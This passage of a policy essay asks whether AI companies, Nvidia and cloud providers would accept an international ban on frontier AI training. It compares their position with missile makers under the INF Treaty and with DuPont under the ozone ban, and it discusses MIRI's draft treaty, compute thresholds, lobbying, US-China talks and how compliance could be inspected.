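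The other four conditions help but are not decisive. Companies accepted the ozone ban without a single buyer that wanted it, and in the A-12 case having such a buyer did not secure their consent. A weapons ban, however, cannot go ahead if the buyer refuses, as with landmines. Nearly complete production reduces the companies' loss but has little effect by itself. A matching sacrifice by a rival seems to matter most to companies that compete with foreign firms, as DuPont did, and much less to a contractor whose only customer is its own government. Inspection matters when it reaches into private plants, and then the companies' role in writing the rules seems to matter more than who pays.

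The six cases are fairly good evidence for ruling conditions out, because one well-documented exception is enough if the table describes it correctly. But they can't do much to show that a condition is necessary. Six conditions that can each be present or absent make 64 possible combinations, and the table covers at most six. Conditions also tend to occur together, since a government that wants a ban is likely to stop buying, which ends production and lowers exposure before anyone signs.

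Judging DuPont's exposure differently would also change the result. If its exposure counts as low because CFCs were a small part of a very large company, then exposure was low in every case where companies accepted a ban. But it was also low during the 12 years when DuPont fought controls, so low exposure cannot have been enough to secure the company's consent.

The choice of cases is another weakness. Four of the five bans became treaties that the United States joined, and the fifth failed in the United States for reasons that had little to do with companies. The best test of whether low exposure is necessary would be a ban that a government dropped because manufacturers objected, but such a ban would have no signing date and few public records. Leaving these cases out makes companies' consent look easier to win than it is.

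## Which of these conditions frontier AI shares

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, does not yet fully meet any of the six conditions. The companies that build it would lose much more from a ban than the missile makers did in 1987. How much more depends on what the ban covers, because an AI company earns money from a model for as long as customers use it. A US-Chinese agreement could meet one condition, a matching sacrifice by a rival, and better inspection technology might eventually meet another.

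### What governments could ban

A company trains a model by using specialised chips to run a vast number of calculations that adjust the model's internal settings, known as weights. It then runs the finished model on similar chips and charges customers to use it. A government could ban training above a certain size, stop companies from releasing new models, or order them to withdraw models already in use.

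The most detailed proposal for a training ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects AI far more capable than people to wipe out humanity if anyone builds it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by MIRI's governance team, sets out a draft treaty for the United States and China to lead. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) in total and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone could do smaller runs freely.

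Companies have already trained models above that limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by the middle of that year. The draft would let people keep using those models, but it would ban training another as large or retraining an old one with more than 10²³ FLOP.

A ban on releases would also leave existing models on sale. Companies could not sell new models, which would remove most of the reason to train them, but they could still use them internally. A government worried about what a model could do, and not just about who could buy it, would probably want to limit training as well.

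Withdrawing AI models already in use is the closest match to destroying deployed missiles, but the makers would lose money. Martin Marietta lost nothing when its Pershing IIs were crushed, because the Army had already paid for them. An AI company keeps its model and sells access to it, so a withdrawal would cut off current revenue. Governments also could not fully enforce a withdrawal, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using those copies.

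| Ban | Closest parallel in the INF Treaty | What OpenAI and Anthropic could still sell |
|---|---|---|
| Training above a threshold | End of production and flight tests | Existing models and small new ones |
| Release of new models | None | Existing models |
| Withdrawal of models in use | Destruction of deployed missiles | Little, unless older models were exempt |

### How much the companies would lose

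OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell little except access to frontier models. An order to withdraw those models would end most of their sales at once. A ban on training new models would cost them less in the first months, because they could keep selling existing ones, but it would take away the growth their investors are paying for. By comparison, Martin Marietta's likely loss from the INF Treaty was around 1 per cent of its sales.

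Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, is almost as exposed. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, data centres supplied $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue, or 93 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Data centres also use these chips to run finished models and for many kinds of ordinary AI, so a training ban would threaten only part of that revenue, and the published figures do not show how much. If only a tenth of it were lost, Nvidia's total revenue would still fall by about 9 per cent, nearly twice the share that Martin Marietta could have lost on the least favourable assumptions.

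Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon could survive any of the three bans because they also sell advertising, software or retail goods. But they have spent heavily on AI. The biggest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the October quarter alone. They own their chips and buildings, so unlike the missile makers, they would bear the loss if a ban left them idle.

The exposure is also growing, whereas the missile makers' had almost disappeared by the signing. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 110 per cent in a year, so the same ban would have put about $51 billion of quarterly sales at risk in the autumn of 2025 and more than twice that a year later. The company forecast total revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

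Production is therefore far from complete. By October 2026 Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion for parts and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. It expects to take $203 billion of that in its next financial year. In 1987 the Pentagon would have needed about $254 million to finish buying both banned missiles. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Nvidia's is a company's promise to its suppliers and the Pentagon's is a customer's remaining bill. But under a ban Nvidia might have to pay for memory chips it could no longer use, whereas nobody owed Martin Marietta's suppliers for Pershing IIs that the Army had not ordered.

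### What they could still sell

Martin Marietta could turn to other missiles and to rockets. For AI companies, the most important follow-on work after a training ban would be the product they already sell. Scher and colleagues would let companies run existing models on their chips under supervision and encourage specialized AI for uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars.

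A ban on training large models might be good business for AI companies for a few years. They would save the cost of training, and no newcomer could legally build a larger rival. DuPont hoped for a similar advantage from its substitutes for CFCs, but it expected to sell them at a much higher price. AI companies would have no new product to charge more for. Their ageing models would compete with published ones that customers could run themselves, and prices would probably fall.

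Nvidia could keep selling chips, since AI chips typically last only a few years and data centres would need replacements. Under the MIRI draft, the governments running the agreement could cap yearly production at roughly what replacement and "modest expansion" required. The draft would also restrict research into faster or more efficient AI chips, which would hurt Nvidia badly because customers buy each new generation for its speed. Nvidia's latest system, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of shipments. Customers are eager to buy whatever Nvidia makes next, whereas Martin Marietta had no likely buyer for a Pershing III.

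Sales to China might make up for some of this. Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China in its forecast for the quarter to January 2027. Under the MIRI draft, chip sales between member countries would normally be approved, and China would be a founding member. Nvidia could therefore gain sales there, although the cap on production would limit them and other American laws might still block them.

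Withdrawing existing models would leave the companies with much less. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to fall back on smaller models, if the ban allowed them, while the cloud companies would still have their older businesses. The cloud companies would therefore have the least to lose, but they are among Nvidia's largest customers and would be left with the chips they had bought.

### Who buys frontier AI

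No government could end frontier AI by ceasing to buy it, as the Pentagon could with the Pershing II. Hyperscalers accounted for 56 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter. The rest, $47.5 billion, came from smaller AI cloud firms, industrial companies and other businesses, and had almost tripled in a year. These categories do not separate out government purchases, so the exact public share cannot be calculated from them, but the growth plainly comes from commercial demand.

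Congress would therefore have to forbid private companies from selling to private customers, as it has done before to carry out treaties. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies and the changes to the Clean Air Act that put the Montreal Protocol into effect. On this condition, AI companies are much more like DuPont than General Dynamics.

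A ban could also cost the government money. Under the US Constitution, the government must pay for private property it takes for public use, and Scher and colleagues suggest it might use this power to gather AI chips into monitored sites. Their draft would let most owners keep their chips, which should limit the cost. If companies expected payment, they would have less reason to resist, but the expense would make Congress more likely to hesitate.

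### Trump, the committees and the voters

Unlike the missile makers, who would have had to oppose their own president, AI companies that oppose a limit in late 2026 have the president on their side. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that he does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China.

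Parts of the AI industry have also tried to shape Congress, and have spent far more on it than the missile makers ever did. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, 2026). *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that Meta set up a separate committee, partly to fight state AI laws.

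The AI industry is divided over regulation, so it has no single position that a trade association could present to the Senate. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, which backs candidates who want more government oversight of AI. No missile maker is known to have funded a campaign for stricter arms control.

None of this money concerned a treaty. The main dispute was whether Congress should pass national rules that override state laws, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Leading the Future (2025) described its aim as a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework" and did not mention international limits. Donors who spend this much to avoid differing state rules would presumably spend more to stop a ban on their main product. This inference rests on what the donors have done, whereas the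 missile makers' views have to be guessed from their silence.

The committees' results in the November 2026 midterm elections do not show which side voters preferred. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided, while 10 of the 17 candidates backed by Public First won. But Leading the Future had backed many people in safe seats. It also spent $8 million helping to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a June Democratic primary in which Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

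Two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. In another exit poll finding, 56 per cent called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. In September 2025 Gallup found that 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. These answers suggest that an AI limit could be popular, as the INF Treaty was, but none of the polls included a question about a ban. Some people who worry about data centres object to one being built near them and may have no view on training thresholds.

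In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) interpret the Democrats' victory as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. They also describe national conditions that strongly disadvantaged Republicans, so AI may have decided fewer races than the winners believe. The new House majority includes members who want to use their committees against the industry. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus, called protection from "AI billionaires" a top priority. These members can investigate companies and write laws, but only a president can negotiate a treaty.

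The largest AI developers have asked for some restraint. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for companies and countries to coordinate on the speed of progress. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The New York Times reported that Brockman also backed out of giving Leading the Future's network a further $25 million in September. His gifts were his own, not OpenAI's, and his reason for stopping is unclear, so the decision is weak evidence of the company's policy. The companies would also lose much less from a slowdown than from a ban, because they could keep selling their current products and would still release new models, only later.

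### What a rival would give up

If a limit bound only American companies, they would lose their customers to foreign competitors. DuPont had the same worry about European producers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, they think the next country would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

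The INF Treaty was easy for Washington to accept because the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles. An AI threshold would tend to put the larger burden on the United States, because its companies are ahead and would have to stop first, giving Chinese companies time to reach the same level. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Chinese companies would give up their hope of overtaking American ones, but that loss is harder to count than the 1,846 missiles the Soviet Union destroyed.

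The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk, though about something much smaller. At a summit in September 2026 they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", the American name for talks on advanced AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the dialogue had started, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He described a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents and said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

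Analysts who spoke to VOA expected arrangements for reporting incidents, not talks covering AI governance as a whole. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

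The INF talks also began with both sides far apart, but Reagan proposed a ban at the start. Neither Trump nor Xi Jinping has proposed limiting what companies may train, so an AI company has no reason yet to plan for a mutual limit.

### What inspectors would have to see

To check a limit on AI training, inspectors need to find the chips and learn what they are being used for. The MIRI draft would require owners to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) and keep it where inspectors could reach it. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold by calculating how long a hidden cluster would take to break the rules.

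An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half capacity would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, in a little over seven days, and the banned level of 10²⁴ in about two years. Someone cheating on this scale could therefore do modest training in secret, but could hardly train a frontier model.

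This calculation will not hold for long if training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²², which the same 16 chips could do in a month. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. The INF Treaty did not have this problem, because a limit of 500 kilometres means the same thing every year.

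Inspectors could monitor large data centres with cameras, measure their electricity use and heat, rerun calculations to check a company's account of its work, or visit in person. They could also allow only slow connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow ones could serve customers but not train large models. Scher and colleagues would eventually like chips to report their own activity. They cite an estimate that ideal versions of this technology would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of little progress in the year after that estimate appeared.

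The cost of inspections is unlikely to be the obstacle. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons, spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting AI data centres at about the same or lower. The AI boom since 2023 has probably made that estimate too low, but even several times as much would be tiny compared with Nvidia's revenue.

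AI companies would find it harder to protect their secrets than missile contractors did. Before a training run of more than 10²² FLOP, a company would have to hand over its training code and give supervised access to its data, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run. Chinese AI companies compete with OpenAI, whereas the Soviet inspectors at Plant 19 did not come from a competitor of General Dynamics. A training method is also simple enough for an inspector to remember. The draft includes access logs and forbids inspectors to remove data, but neither would stop an inspector from understanding what he had read. Dixie Chemical, a specialty manufacturer, feared that one inspection could reveal its methods. AI companies would be in the same position, but they are much larger and could afford to fight.

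### Testing the INF precedent

Baker and the MIRI team both use the INF Treaty as a precedent for AI, but draw lessons from it about verification rather than industry. Baker, who did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, concluded that with enough preparation, the main problems of verifying compliance with AI rules would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had already managed. That preparation would include developing secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' data, and setting up a limited inspection system that governments could strengthen later.

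Baker took each likely objection and found a nuclear agreement that had faced one at least as serious. Companies might not want to reveal where their data centres are, for instance, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their missile bases. This is good evidence that governments can overcome each objection by itself, but weaker evidence that they could overcome all of them at once in an industry that was also losing its most valuable product. Baker set aside other reasons why negotiations might fail, and he says little about lost sales. The nuclear inspections he draws on mostly let power companies keep selling electricity.

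The INF case gives stronger support to his argument for starting small. Moscow and Washington accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones, which mattered more to both. The missile makers' experience also supports it, because inspection began with products that were worth little to them. The nearest AI equivalent might be a duty to declare large data centres, with no limit on what their owners do there.

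Scher and colleagues cite the treaty's 13 years of factory inspections and continuous monitoring at factory gates as precedents for monitoring chip plants. At Magna, an American company tolerated foreign inspectors outside its fence, but its Pershing II work there had already ended, whereas chip plants would be busy with commercial orders. Most advanced chip plants belong to TSMC in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear plants. They acknowledge that inspectors can learn much less about a chip's use from its outside than they can about a missile's, and that data centres would need inspectors or cameras inside.

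Baker notes that the United States and Russia left factory-gate monitoring out of New START, their 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. It also played no part in the INF Treaty's one serious dispute, because the last inspectors had gone home 13 years before the United States accused Russia of cheating. Baker gives satellites and other intelligence most of the credit for detection. Those methods worked partly because a country that wants a reliable missile has to test-fly it, and other countries can track the flight. Companies train AI models indoors, where other countries cannot watch in the same way. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, but a building's size and electricity use do not show what its chips are computing.

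*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the broader objection that weapons inspectors rely on physical measurements any trained expert can repeat, while AI researchers have no comparable way to show in advance that a system will do harm. This is a serious problem for any treaty that limits what models can do, but it matters less for one that counts chips and operations. The MIRI team chose to count them for that reason, although they would have preferred a limit based on ability. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), instead borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which are closer precedents for AI because both put inspectors into working commercial plants.

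### Why AI companies would resist

DuPont and the A-12's builders fought for years over one product among many, whereas the threatened product is nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business.

AI companies would also have better arguments than the missile makers had. A contractor who defended the Pershing II in 1988 had to contradict the Joint Chiefs of Staff. An AI company could say that its products help doctors and programmers, that China might cheat, and that experts disagree about the danger, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. DuPont used scientific disagreement as an argument in the ozone debate, where the science was easier to settle than forecasts about AI systems that nobody has built.

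Existing customers would also object. The Pershing II had few users, but businesses that have built their work around an AI model would complain to Congress if a government took it away. This makes withdrawal by far the hardest of the three bans to pass. The people hurt by a limit on future training rarely lobby, because they don't yet know what they would be missing.

### Why they might accept a mutual limit

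Some AI executives say they are afraid of what they are building. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would go on without him. If they mean it, each may be racing only because the others are, and a limit that stopped them all could leave them better off. Missile makers had no such reason to want the INF Treaty.

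Statements like these are weak evidence, and some are old. Scher and colleagues also quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but he wrote that in 2015, before OpenAI existed. Amodei's warnings carry more weight because he has repeated them while running a company with a lot to lose, and because Anthropic has spent money supporting candidates who would regulate it. Even so, the state and federal rules those candidates support would still let Anthropic sell Claude.

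A company's position would also depend on the level of the limit. OpenAI and Anthropic could accept a ceiling just above their current models much more easily than one at 10²⁴ FLOP, far below them. The higher ceiling would stop the race without forcing anyone back to smaller models, and would save each company the cost of the next, larger training run. But MIRI's team would regard it as too dangerous, since they want to stop well short of any model that might be beyond control.

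AI companies might also prefer writing the rules to having a hostile Congress write them. They could ask for the trade secret protections that the chemical industry won in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and for a promise that Chinese inspectors would never see training code. Offering to support a treaty on such terms, or supporting a specific number in law, would be much better evidence of their intentions than an essay or a letter.

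Nvidia would probably be the last to agree to a treaty. A truce could save OpenAI and Anthropic money they spend competing with each other, but some of that money is Nvidia's income. Nvidia has no rival whose restraint would make up for its lost chip sales, and it has already committed to buying enough from its suppliers for years of growth. It might agree if the treaty reopened the Chinese market and the cap on production left it enough chips to sell there.
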